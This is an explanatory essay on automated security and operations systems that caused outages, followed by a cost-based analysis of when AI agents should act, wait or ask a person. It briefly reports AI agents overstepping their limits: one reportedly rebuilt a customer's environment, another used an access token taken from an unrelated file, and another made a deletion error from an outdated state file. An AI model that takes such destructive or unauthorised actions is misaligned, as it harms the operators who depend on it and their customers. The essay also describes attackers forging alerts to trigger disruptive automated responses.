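On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a new definition file, the list of patterns its software uses to recognise malicious programs. Customers' computers downloaded these files automatically. The new file wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the software removed svchost.exe, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and said the fault had affected less than half a per cent of its business customers. But computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

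In April 2025, Microsoft Entra, which manages logins for organisations, locked users out of their accounts at many organisations. Microsoft had discovered that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, in its internal logs. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, because a thief with those logs might have been able to enter accounts, though it said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. For about five hours on 20 April, the cancellation also triggered false alerts that the same users' passwords might have leaked. Many organisations had set Entra to block any account with such an alert, so the affected employees could not log in until an administrator marked them as safe. The alerts and the blocking were each reasonable automatic steps, but Microsoft controlled the alerts and its customers controlled the blocking, so nobody had tested the two together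 against a mass cancellation.

A longer outage started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the cause was the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up these addresses in DNS, the internet's directory of names. AWS automates the updates so that traffic avoids broken hardware and reaches new capacity. One program plans the updates, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them.

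An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow one overwrote it with its old plan. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deletes plans many generations out of date. It deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and DynamoDB's address disappeared from the directory. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The agent at DataTalks.Club made a similar error with its outdated state file.

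Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Part of the delay came from a second automatic system, which tests the servers behind AWS's load balancers (which spread traffic among them) and removes any that fail. It began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers failed the test, returned to service when they passed, and then failed again. The extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic failover that removed even more working capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic failover.

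Automated repair also prolonged the outage for some users of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing data. When login credentials on their machines expired, Redshift's automation began replacing the machines. AWS couldn't start new ones then, so the replacements stalled and left those customers unable to run queries. Operators finished restoring service to them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's addresses were working again.

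### Real threats, badly handled

In August 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within days someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed the correct Microsoft patch without the owner's consent and restarted the computer. To find its next target, Welchia sent out huge numbers of pings, short messages that test whether an address is in use. This traffic clogged networks and disrupted systems including Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. Welchia had no operator who could stop it, so network staff had to filter the pings and clean the machines. Its author had programmed it to delete itself, but not until 2004.

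CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 also addressed a real threat. It was meant to help the company's security software, which runs in the core of Windows, detect a technique that attackers used to control hacked machines. The new file referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start up, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each one. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

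Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, had a shorter outage on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building web pages. To inspect larger requests for signs of an attack, it raised a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and introduced the change gradually. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the new limit. They didn't need the tool, so they turned it off through a system that changes every server within seconds.

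They did this with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The switch had worked in earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on this type of rule. It skipped the rule as intended. A later piece of code then looked for the rule's result, found nothing and returned an error for every request that reached the affected servers. Websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic went down. Staff reversed the change, and service returned after 25 minutes. The urgent change that protected customers did no reported harm. The outage came from a minor cleanup, which could also have gone through the gradual system.

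| Case | Guarded against | Faulty step | Time to stop or reverse it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | Blaster and the flaw it used | Flood of pings | Nobody could | Until staff cleaned each network |
| McAfee | New viruses | Healthy Windows file removed | Hours | Longer, machine by machine |
| CrowdStrike | An attack technique | File that crashed Windows | 78 minutes | Ten days for about 99 per cent |
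| Entra | Theft of stored tokens | False alerts that blocked accounts | About 5 hours | Until administrators cleared each alert |
| DynamoDB | Outdated addresses and failed hardware | Live plan deleted | Under 3 hours | About 14.5 hours for most services |
| Cloudflare | The React flaw | Testing tool turned off everywhere at once | About 25 minutes | About 25 minutes |

McAfee and CrowdStrike both had a correction ready within hours, but recovery took much longer, mainly because the fault had disabled the machines that needed to receive it. Cloudflare's servers could still accept instructions while they returned errors to visitors. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends partly on whether the connection needed to undo it still works.

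CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had a slow, staged route for ordinary software and a faster one for protective changes. The faster route exists because attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours, but a staged release lets a company discover a harmful change before it reaches everyone. After its outage, CrowdStrike began staging its detection updates too. Cloudflare (2025) named its repair programme "Code Orange: Fail Small" and decided that when a settings file is corrupt, its systems should use the last good version or let traffic through unchecked, instead of blocking it. Letting traffic through keeps websites running during a fault but gives up some protection, and Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose whether to allow or block it.

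### Going offline on purpose

In October 2026 many organisations deliberately caused their own outages. In August the security firm Calif had used an OpenAI model to find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's developers kept the flaws confidential while they prepared a fix, but details leaked online on 20 October, a day before the planned release. For most of a day, attackers had information about the flaws while most site owners had no patch.

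*European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Dutch and Finnish government agencies took sites offline before the PHP fix arrived. The Dutch cybersecurity agency shut down its own site. The Netherlands also suspended DigiD, its national digital identity service, which must have blocked logins to other services that depend on it. Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026) reports that hospital sites, the Port of Rotterdam's site and Denmark's national platform for communication between schools and parents also went offline.

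These shutdowns were a reasonable choice. Cloudflare was already seeing early attacks. It updated its filters but called them a stopgap, and PHP's security team warned that measures short of the patch would not make a server safe. The expected disruption was also short. Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) reports that the developers had announced they would release the patch at 14:00 UTC the next day. Turning a website off and on again need not destroy any data, so an organisation that knew where it used PHP could estimate the disruption in advance as some hours without a website, but many didn't know. Don Smith of the security company Sophos says in The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* (2026) that the immediate challenge was finding every place where PHP ran.

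It is hard to say how many of the shutdowns were needless. The flaws and attacks were real, but nobody can know whether an attacker would have reached a particular school platform that afternoon. McAfee's error, by contrast, was obvious as soon as someone looked at the deleted file. Operators usually can't check a containment action that way, so they learn little from it that would help with the next decision.

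### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's e-mail service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. He explained that many organisations were patching old systems, and that taking systems down and bringing them back up sometimes goes wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). In WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, Senator Mark Warner says that AI finds flaws so quickly that organisations feel great pressure to patch them immediately, often all at once.

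The NSA outage fits this explanation best. Clayton said the agency's classified network had failed to come back as expected after PHP patching, and *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several unnamed sources who told CBS News much the same. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* gives Microsoft's account of its e-mail outage, which lasted almost 24 hours. A fix deployed in July had introduced a defect into the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's Teams service switched over to the same gateway as part of routine resilience measures, which increased the load. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already offline for another reason. At the busiest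 time of the US day, the defect began to freeze servers.

Microsoft's systems then sent the frozen servers' traffic to the remaining ones, as designed. Those froze as well, and in less than two hours more than 80 per cent had stopped responding. A separate safeguard that should have kept the fault within one part of the network also failed. Servers that engineers restarted froze again under the waiting traffic. Redirecting traffic works when a few servers fail for unrelated reasons, but it spreads the damage when the load itself makes them fail. Microsoft found no indication that AI agents had played a part, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

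Air traffic control failed during the replacement of old copper lines with fibre. On 13 November a new router in Arkansas flooded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network with connection attempts, and older equipment became unstable. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two kinds of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new one, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress, "We had a bad installation", according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). None of these accounts involves a security patch.

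The ground stop that followed was a containment action. The FAA stopped departures because it could no longer rely on the radio and radar that still worked. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that not all cancellations were due to the stop. Few people would call the stop needless, since about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and had to land safely.

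Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that JPMorgan blamed a software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release earlier the same day. Apple blamed an internal update. Either change might have been a security patch, but neither company said so. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless attributes the banks' problems to a rapid succession of security patches. United reported a technical issue that took some of its pilots' applications offline for 30 minutes.

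According to the companies' own evidence, emergency patching explains one of the six outages well and could explain two or three more. Clayton described the outages more broadly in his testimony to Congress on 18 November, calling them separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Anews, *US intelligence director says recent service outages not state-sponsored attack*, 2026). His description fits nearly all of the cases, but only because it includes most of what operators do to their systems.

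Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asked whether the number of outages had been unusual. His team compared the previous week with the 52 weeks before it and found that outages "were up a little bit", MeriTalk (2026) reports. If he meant the calendar week, his figures include the outages at Microsoft and the FAA but not those at JPMorgan, Apple or the NSA. US reports to Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, rose to four times their usual level, according to UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week*. Both findings can be true because a few outages at very large services can produce millions of complaints. João (2026), in *The Internet Brief #2*, notes that AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month in autumn 2025.

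Karas's comparison weakens the claim that a surge in patching caused a surge in outages, since outages were not much more common that week than in the year he compared it with. It doesn't show that patching is safe. Rushed patches may have made some outages larger without adding many to the total, or may already have been causing outages throughout that year.

### Protective relays, where someone counts

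Electricity grids have better figures. A protective relay monitors a power line or other equipment and triggers a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. This is a containment action, and its collateral cost is the loss of whatever the breaker disconnects. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires equipment owners to review these operations and report the incorrect ones, called misoperations. According to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), NERC calculates each region's misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by all operations of the protection system.

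WECC, the body responsible for the western grid, reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 per cent. In the Midwest, the rate was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, the lowest in six years. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen expected a similar rate for 2025. Roughly one relay operation in 20 is wrong, even though relays are an old technology with a narrow job and engineers have spent decades improving them.

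Misoperations include relays that failed to trip or tripped too slowly as well as those that tripped needlessly, so the rate of needless trips in the western figure is at most 4.3 per cent. Microsoft's precision claim for Defender's automatic isolation implies that about 1 per cent of isolations are needless. The relay figure is more trustworthy, because the owners examine operations individually and report to an outside body. But it also depends on the weather, since a stormy year causes more real faults and therefore more correct trips, which lowers the rate even if the relays are no better.

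A misoperation rate of a few per cent is tolerable partly because grid operators build in spare capacity, so losing one line rarely cuts anyone off. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC found the grid as a whole continued to perform reliably in 2025. A needless trip becomes dangerous when it coincides with a real fault, and ReliabilityFirst warns that a misoperation can make a grid event much more severe.

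### What carries over to AI agents

The AWS failure shows how a check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time a program acts on it. An agent that inspects a server, spends several minutes on a diagnosis and then acts has the same weakness. It should check the target again immediately before acting, above all before deleting anything. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove, and a similar limit would suit agents. Such a limit reduces the damage even when the program is wrong about the cause, and it doesn't require judging whether a particular removal is justified.

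The risk of combining separate systems also applies to agents. The Entra lockouts came from an alert and a response controlled by different organisations, and an agent can raise such an alert or respond to it. A company that lets an agent isolate machines based on another vendor's alerts is exposed to any change the vendor later makes to those alerts.

Fixed automation repeats the same error everywhere it runs, which is why a single CrowdStrike file could disable millions of computers. The repetition also helps engineers reproduce the fault, find the faulty line and correct it once. An agent, by contrast, can take actions that nobody programmed. AWS's clean-up program could delete the wrong plan, but it could not rebuild a customer's environment, as Kiro reportedly did, or use an access token from an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did. Engineers can test a fixed program's few actions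 in many conditions, but they cannot test agent actions that they have not anticipated.

Like earlier automation, AI agents may repeat one mistake many times. If thousands of companies run agents on the same model, one misleading alert could lead many of those agents to make the same mistake at once.

An agent's flexibility might also prevent some of these outages. AWS's health checks treated each failed test as a sign that the server was faulty. An engineer who saw healthy servers repeatedly fail and then pass would soon suspect the test, and a capable agent might too. Post-mortems cannot show how often fixed automation or agents make the right decision, and automated mitigation has also worked well where operators have measured it. Relay owners can calculate an error rate because relay operations are all similar. A single rate for agents would combine restarts with deletions, so a useful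 count would have to record each kind of action separately.

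## Calculating when to act and when to wait

Nobody has a reliable error rate for agents, but an operator can still calculate how sure an agent should be before it acts. The operator compares the collateral harm an action would cause with the harm it is likely to prevent. The result is an action threshold, the probability of a real threat or fault above which acting does less harm on average than doing nothing.

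### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it will do if the agent does nothing, e the share of that harm that acting prevents, and C the collateral cost of the action. If the agent acts, the company incurs C whether or not the threat is real.

If the agent does nothing, the expected loss is pH. If it acts, the company loses C for certain, plus whatever harm the action fails to prevent, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)H. Acting is cheaper when

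p × e × H > C

and dividing both sides by eH gives the threshold:

p > C / (eH)

Suppose that isolating the suspect payment server until the next morning would cost $40,000 in lost sales and that a theft would cost $500,000. Isolation would prevent 80 per cent of the theft losses, or $400,000, because the thief would already have some of the card numbers. Isolation is therefore worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 10 per cent, which is $40,000 divided by $400,000.

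| Probability of an intruder | Expected loss if the agent waits | Expected loss if it isolates the server |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 |

A 10 per cent threshold is justified even though nine out of ten isolations at that level of belief are needless, because each correct one saves $400,000, which covers the cost of all ten. Microsoft claims 99 per cent precision for Defender's automatic isolation. If Defender reaches that figure by acting only when an attack is nearly certain, a company with these costs would be better off if it acted on less certainty, even though this would cause more needless isolations.

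The threshold also depends on how late the alert comes. If the thief has been at work for hours and isolation would prevent only 40 per cent of the harm, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. If isolation would prevent less than 8 per cent, it does more harm than it prevents, even when the thief is certainly there.

Rare disasters can matter more than the ordinary cost. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that isolating the server brings down another system that depends on it, at a cost of $5 million. That adds $50,000 to the expected cost, so C rises to $90,000 and the threshold to 22.5 per cent. More than half of C now comes from this risk, which an agent would probably miss if it estimated C from its last few isolations.

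### How much an alert proves

The rule depends on p, which is easy to overestimate. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and that one case in 1,000 is a real intrusion. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are intrusions, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, so an alert is about 9 per cent likely to be right, although the detector's accuracy might suggest 99 per cent.

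For the payment server, 9 per cent is just below the 10 per cent threshold, so the agent should not isolate the server on that alert alone. If another system might depend on the server, 9 per cent is far too low.

A detector that caught every intrusion would raise the probability that an alert signals a real one only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 harmless cases would raise it to about 50 per cent. A second alert from an equally good, independent detector would raise it to about 91 per cent, but real detectors are seldom independent. A supplier's unannounced reporting tool, for example, would probably set off both for the same reason.

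The base rate (how common real intrusions are) also changes. If intrusions become ten times as common, an alert from the same detector is right half the time. When attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws in October 2026, an alert on an unpatched web server deserved much more weight than it did a week earlier.

### Putting costs on attacks and responses

Security researchers were working on this trade-off decades before companies had language-model agents. In 2002, Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, criticised developers for trying to catch as many attacks as possible without asking which ones were worth a response. They gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost, in points:

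| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a machine | 100 | 40 to 60 |
| Gaining an ordinary user's access from outside | 50 | 20 to 40 |
| Knocking out a service | 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Probing for information | 2 | 5 to 7 |

They then multiply the points by the target's importance, which ranges from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall or router. If the response would do more harm than the attack, the system only logs the attack.

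Lee and colleagues tested this on traffic from a simulated military network. Their cost-sensitive systems achieved 88 to 96 per cent of the saving possible with a perfect detector that responded only when a response was worthwhile. Systems that responded to every attack they detected achieved 71 to 79 per cent. The most accurate detector did not have the lowest total cost, because some mistakes were more costly than others.

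The importance of the target multiplies both costs, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the whole rule amounts to ignoring probes. One suggested way to set the points is to decide first that probes deserve no response and then choose a response cost that produces this answer. The test's finding that ignoring an attack saves money therefore depends on a prior decision that the attack isn't worth a response.

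Their decision rule also leaves out p and compares the two costs as if the detector were always right. They apply a penalty for false alarms, which can equal the damage from knocking out the same service, but they use it only to score the system afterwards. For an attack with a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60, including a penalty of 30 in the decision would raise the threshold for acting from 60 to 69 per cent. The omission did little harm in their test, where the detectors were wrong in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases, but it would matter a great deal where only 9 per cent of alerts are real.

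In the same year, Toth and Kruegel of the Technical University Vienna worked on the dependencies between services. They criticised most response systems of the time as inflexible because they used a fixed table that paired each attack with a response. Such a system makes the same firewall change whether ten other services need the blocked connection or none do.

In the payment server example, being able to look up dependencies lowers the expected loss by almost $20,000, even though the lookup reveals nothing about the intruder. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an intruder at 15 per cent. If it doesn't know whether another system depends on the server, the threshold for isolating it is 22.5 per cent, so the agent should wait, at an expected loss of $75,000. If it can look this up, 99 times out of 100 it will find no dependency and can isolate the server. The expected loss with the lookup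 is about $55,000.

Later researchers often used ranks in place of money. In *REACT*, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) designed a system that lets a car respond to an attack on its own computers without waiting for the manufacturer's security staff. The system rates an attack's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as none, low, medium or high, and converts these ratings to 0, 1, 10 and 100. It also scores driving conditions, such as the car's speed and the state of the road. The paper lists 33 possible responses, including doing nothing.

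Ranks are easier to agree on than dollar amounts, but they also weigh harms against each other. On this scale, one high impact counts as much as ten medium ones. A high impact on privacy counts as much as a high impact on safety unless someone weights them differently. In the older method that Hamad and colleagues adapted, safety counted ten times as much as privacy.

*Survivor* (Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues, 2019) focuses on making the response to an intrusion less disruptive. Administrators rate the harm from each privilege a service might lose and from each kind of malicious behaviour. After an intrusion, the system restores the affected service from a snapshot and removes some of its privileges until a patch is available. A web server that lost permission to write files, for example, could no longer log its visitors, but it would still serve pages, and attackers who got back in could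 not change its files.

Narrow responses like these change the calculation. Suppose that blocking only the unfamiliar address costs $5,000 and prevents 40 per cent of the harm, since the intruder may have another way out. The block is then worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is above 2.5 per cent. Fully isolating the server prevents twice as much harm but costs eight times as much, so it is the better choice only above 17.5 per cent. With a 9 per cent chance of an intruder, the agent should block the address.

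### Deciding again every thirty seconds

So far the agent has decided only once. In practice it can watch a little longer and decide again. Mathematicians call the problem of choosing the best moment to act "optimal stopping". *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies it to a company network that customers and attackers enter through the same gateway. The defender's only action is to block the gateway, which cuts off everyone.

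The model proceeds in steps of 30 seconds. If no intrusion has started yet, there is a 20 per cent chance that one starts at the next step, and an intrusion never ends on its own. The defender cannot observe an intrusion directly, so it uses the numbers of severe alerts, lesser alerts and login attempts to maintain a belief, b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. At each step it first raises b to allow for the chance that an intrusion has just begun. It then adjusts b by Bayes' rule, raising it if the new counts are more typical of an intrusion than of ordinary traffic and lowering it if they are less typical.

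Next it compares blocking with waiting. Blocking earns 100 points if an intrusion is under way and loses 100 if not, so its expected value is 200b − 100. Waiting earns 10 points for keeping the service running but loses 100 if an intrusion is under way, so its expected value is 10 − 100b plus the expected value of deciding again at the next step.

Hammar and Stadler illustrate this with a simplified case. Ordinary traffic produces between zero and four alerts per step, all equally likely, and an intrusion produces between zero and five, so a count of five proves an intrusion. They calculate that the defender should block the gateway once b reaches about 0.357.

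At a belief of 0.357, blocking and waiting both have an expected value of about −29 points. Waiting one more step loses about 26 points on average and leaves the defender in a position worth about −3. There is an 8 per cent chance that a count of five will settle whether there is an intrusion. Otherwise the defender blocks anyway, with a somewhat higher belief. Above 0.357 blocking is better, so the defender should act even when an intrusion is still less likely than not.

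The answer in this example also depends heavily on the assumed rate of attack. If the count never reaches five, the belief still climbs to 0.17, then 0.30, then 0.39, and the defender blocks the gateway after the third step without having seen anything unusual. That makes sense if an intrusion has a 20 per cent chance of starting every 30 seconds, but almost no real company faces a rate that high.

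The proof that a threshold is the best policy has two parts. First, if blocking is best at two different beliefs, it is also best at every belief between them, because the value of blocking is a straight line in b, while the value of the best policy is a curve that bends upwards and never drops below that line. Second, blocking is best when the defender is certain of an intrusion, because another step can only lose points. The beliefs at which the defender should block therefore form one unbroken range ending at certainty.

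Hammar and Stadler also trained a program on simulated attacks to decide when to block, without giving it the value of b. It came close to the best possible score and learned a rough threshold of about 130 alerts in total. Blocking at the first alert was too early in 80 per cent of the simulated runs.

A second paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), gives the defender three actions to take in a fixed order: revoking users' certificates (the digital credentials they log in with), blocking addresses that have triggered alerts, and blocking the gateway. It proves that each action has its own threshold and that the thresholds never decrease from one action to the next, provided that higher counts make an intrusion more likely. In the paper's model, the first two actions interrupt service for one step, while blocking the gateway ends it permanently.

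The researchers tested the learned policies on an emulated network, a working software copy with 31 components. The policies stopped nearly all intrusions and seldom acted before one had begun, though they acted early more often against stealthy attackers. They also did much better than Snort, a standard intrusion detection program, set to drop suspicious traffic automatically. However, each round of testing on the emulated network covered only five runs, and the attackers followed a fixed script.

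Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), considers attackers who adapt to the defender. He writes that researchers had previously validated provably optimal response systems only by analysis or in simulation. He ran his own tests on emulated networks, which are more realistic, but no real customer lost service when a policy made a mistake.

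### Actions that nobody can undo

In Hammar and Stadler's models, the defender never reopens the gateway after blocking it. A real operator can reopen it, which is a reason to block it sooner, because the company gets most of its service back if the alarm proves false. After an irreversible action, the agent may learn that it was wrong but can't correct the mistake.

Suppose the agent could delete the payment server's environment and rebuild it. This would prevent the same 80 per cent of the harm as isolation but cost $200,000, mostly from losing records that exist nowhere else. Under the basic rule, the agent should delete only if the chance of an intruder is above 50 per cent. If the agent puts that chance at 60 per cent, deletion has an expected loss of $260,000, against $300,000 for doing nothing, so the agent should delete.

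Now suppose that examining the server's disk would show within an hour whether there is an intruder, who could steal another $50,000 worth of data in that time. If the agent waits for the result, it deletes the environment only when there is an intruder, and the expected loss falls to $210,000. Waiting is better if the probability of an intruder is below 80 per cent.

A general formula gives this higher bar. Let r be the part of the cost that the company cannot get back if the alarm proves false, and d the extra harm that a real threat does while the agent waits for an answer. Acting at once is better when

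p > r / (r + d)

The formula assumes that the examination will give a conclusive answer while acting is still worthwhile. For deletion, r is $200,000 and d is $50,000, so the threshold is 80 per cent. Isolation is easier to reverse, because the company can reconnect the server as soon as the examination clears it. If an hour offline costs $5,000, then r is $5,000 and the threshold is about 9 per cent. Once isolation has cut off any intruder, d is close to zero and the threshold for deletion rises towards 100 per cent. The agent should therefore usually isolate the server, examine it, and delete the environment only if there is an intruder.

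For Grigorev's duplicate cloud resources and the login mismatch at PocketOS, d was practically zero, so an agent needed to be close to 100 per cent certain before deleting anything without checking.

Waiting loses its advantage when the evidence is poor or the harm is fast. If the thief could take $200,000 worth of data in that hour, the probability needed to justify deletion would fall back to 50 per cent. If the examination might be inconclusive, the threshold lies between 50 per cent and the earlier, higher figure. The agent can also ask a person while it waits.

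### When nobody knows the costs

Few companies know the numbers these formulas need. Suppose the estimates for the payment server could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so that isolation costs between $20,000 and $80,000 and a theft between $250,000 and $1 million. The threshold could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 40 per cent. The chance of the rare disaster is even harder to estimate. If isolating the server has a 5 per cent chance of bringing down the other system, rather than 1 per cent, the threshold is 72.5 per cent. A company that has isolated its payment server only twice has too little data to know which figure is right.

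Lee and colleagues warned that trying to express every cost in money usually gives misleading results, and recommended comparing the relative sizes of the costs. They contrasted computer security with credit-card fraud, where the card company can compare the amount of a suspicious payment with the cost of investigating it.

Rough numbers are still useful because the threshold depends only on the ratio of C to eH, and many decisions are not close to it. With the ranges above, an agent that puts the chance of an intruder at 60 per cent should isolate the server whichever estimates are right, and one that puts it at 1 per cent should leave the server running. Between 2.5 and 40 per cent, the answer depends on which estimates are right, so a narrower action or a better estimate of the costs is most useful in that range.

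### Attackers who want the agent to act

Everything so far assumes that the evidence comes from a source that has no stake in what the agent does. An attacker who understands the agent can fake the evidence and let the agent do the damage.

In *Re: Cisco PIX firwalls*, a post to a mailing list for Snort users, counter.spy (2002) described a security product that blocked any attacking address for half an hour. The poster could stop administrators from connecting to their own machines by sending fake attacks with forged source addresses. This is one anonymous, self-described newbie's experience with one product, but the trick follows directly from the design.

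Fake attacks also make the base rate inaccurate. If an attacker adds 1,000 fake alerts to the 1,098 in the earlier example, the chance that a given alert is real drops from 9 per cent to less than 5. An agent that still assumes 9 per cent will act too often, and the attacker can cause needless isolations that cost the company $40,000 each while spending almost nothing.

Raising the threshold gives attackers a different opportunity. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who overload a detection system with malicious traffic, then carry out the real intrusion. They add that a response team with too many reports may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks. Patient attackers can also stay below a fixed threshold. In Hammar and Stadler's measurements, the alerts during an expert's attack mostly looked like those from ordinary traffic.

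A better defence is to give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. An attacker can easily forge a source address but has to break into the payment server to change a file on it. Capping disruptive actions per hour would also limit what an attacker could provoke, though it might stop the agent from responding fully to a large attack.

### Losses that fall on other people

The basic rule doesn't specify whose losses C and H include. A company will naturally start with its own. Lee and colleagues tie the costs to each organisation's assets and policies, which makes it easy to overlook losses to outsiders.

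Suppose the payment company's $40,000 figure leaves out $60,000 in sales that shops lose while the server is offline. Including those sales raises C to $100,000 and the threshold from 10 to 25 per cent. But if the $500,000 figure for the theft also leaves out $500,000 in losses to cardholders, H is $1 million and the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. The omissions nearly cancel out here, but they may not in other cases. A company that counts only its own losses will isolate too readily when outsiders bear most of the disruption, and not readily enough when they bear most of the losses from theft.

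A decision that counts everyone's losses may still be unfair, because it gives a dollar lost by a shop the same weight as a dollar saved for a cardholder. The shop never agreed to that exchange, and it may be much less able to absorb the loss than the payment company. The company could compensate shops for needless isolations, so that it would at least bear that part of C itself.

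## Calculating when to ask a person first

An agent that doubts an alert can ask a person before acting. Asking takes some of that person's time, and any attack continues until the answer arrives, but a good answer can keep the agent from acting needlessly or failing to act when it should.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) covers how to calculate when software should ask the user before acting. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's e-mail in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

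Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. An unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted calendar, but someone who wants the calendar would rather get it immediately than be asked first. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of each choice is a straight line in p, and the best choice at any p is the one with the highest line. Doing nothing is best at low probabilities, acting is best at high ones, and asking is best in between, unless questions are too annoying to ever be worthwhile.

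Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should need stronger evidence before it acts. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut should then act on weaker evidence. Users could enter their own utilities or simply set the two thresholds. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does, even if nobody has written that judgement down.

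### The payment server with a third option

Suppose again that isolating the payment server costs $40,000 and that a theft costs $500,000, all but $100,000 of which isolation can prevent. Asking an engineer first takes $500 of the engineer's time. If there is an intruder, the delay adds $60,000 of harm, and the engineer then decides correctly.

If there is an intruder, asking costs $200,000 plus the $500: $40,000 for isolation, $100,000 for the harm isolation can't prevent, and $60,000 for the delay. If there is no intruder, the engineer leaves the server running, so asking costs only the $500.

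| Probability of an intruder | Do nothing | Isolate at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p | $500,000p | $40,000 + $100,000p | $500 + $200,000p |
| 0.1% | $500 | $40,100 | $700 |
| 9% | $45,000 | $49,000 | $18,500 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,500 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $90,000 | $100,500 |

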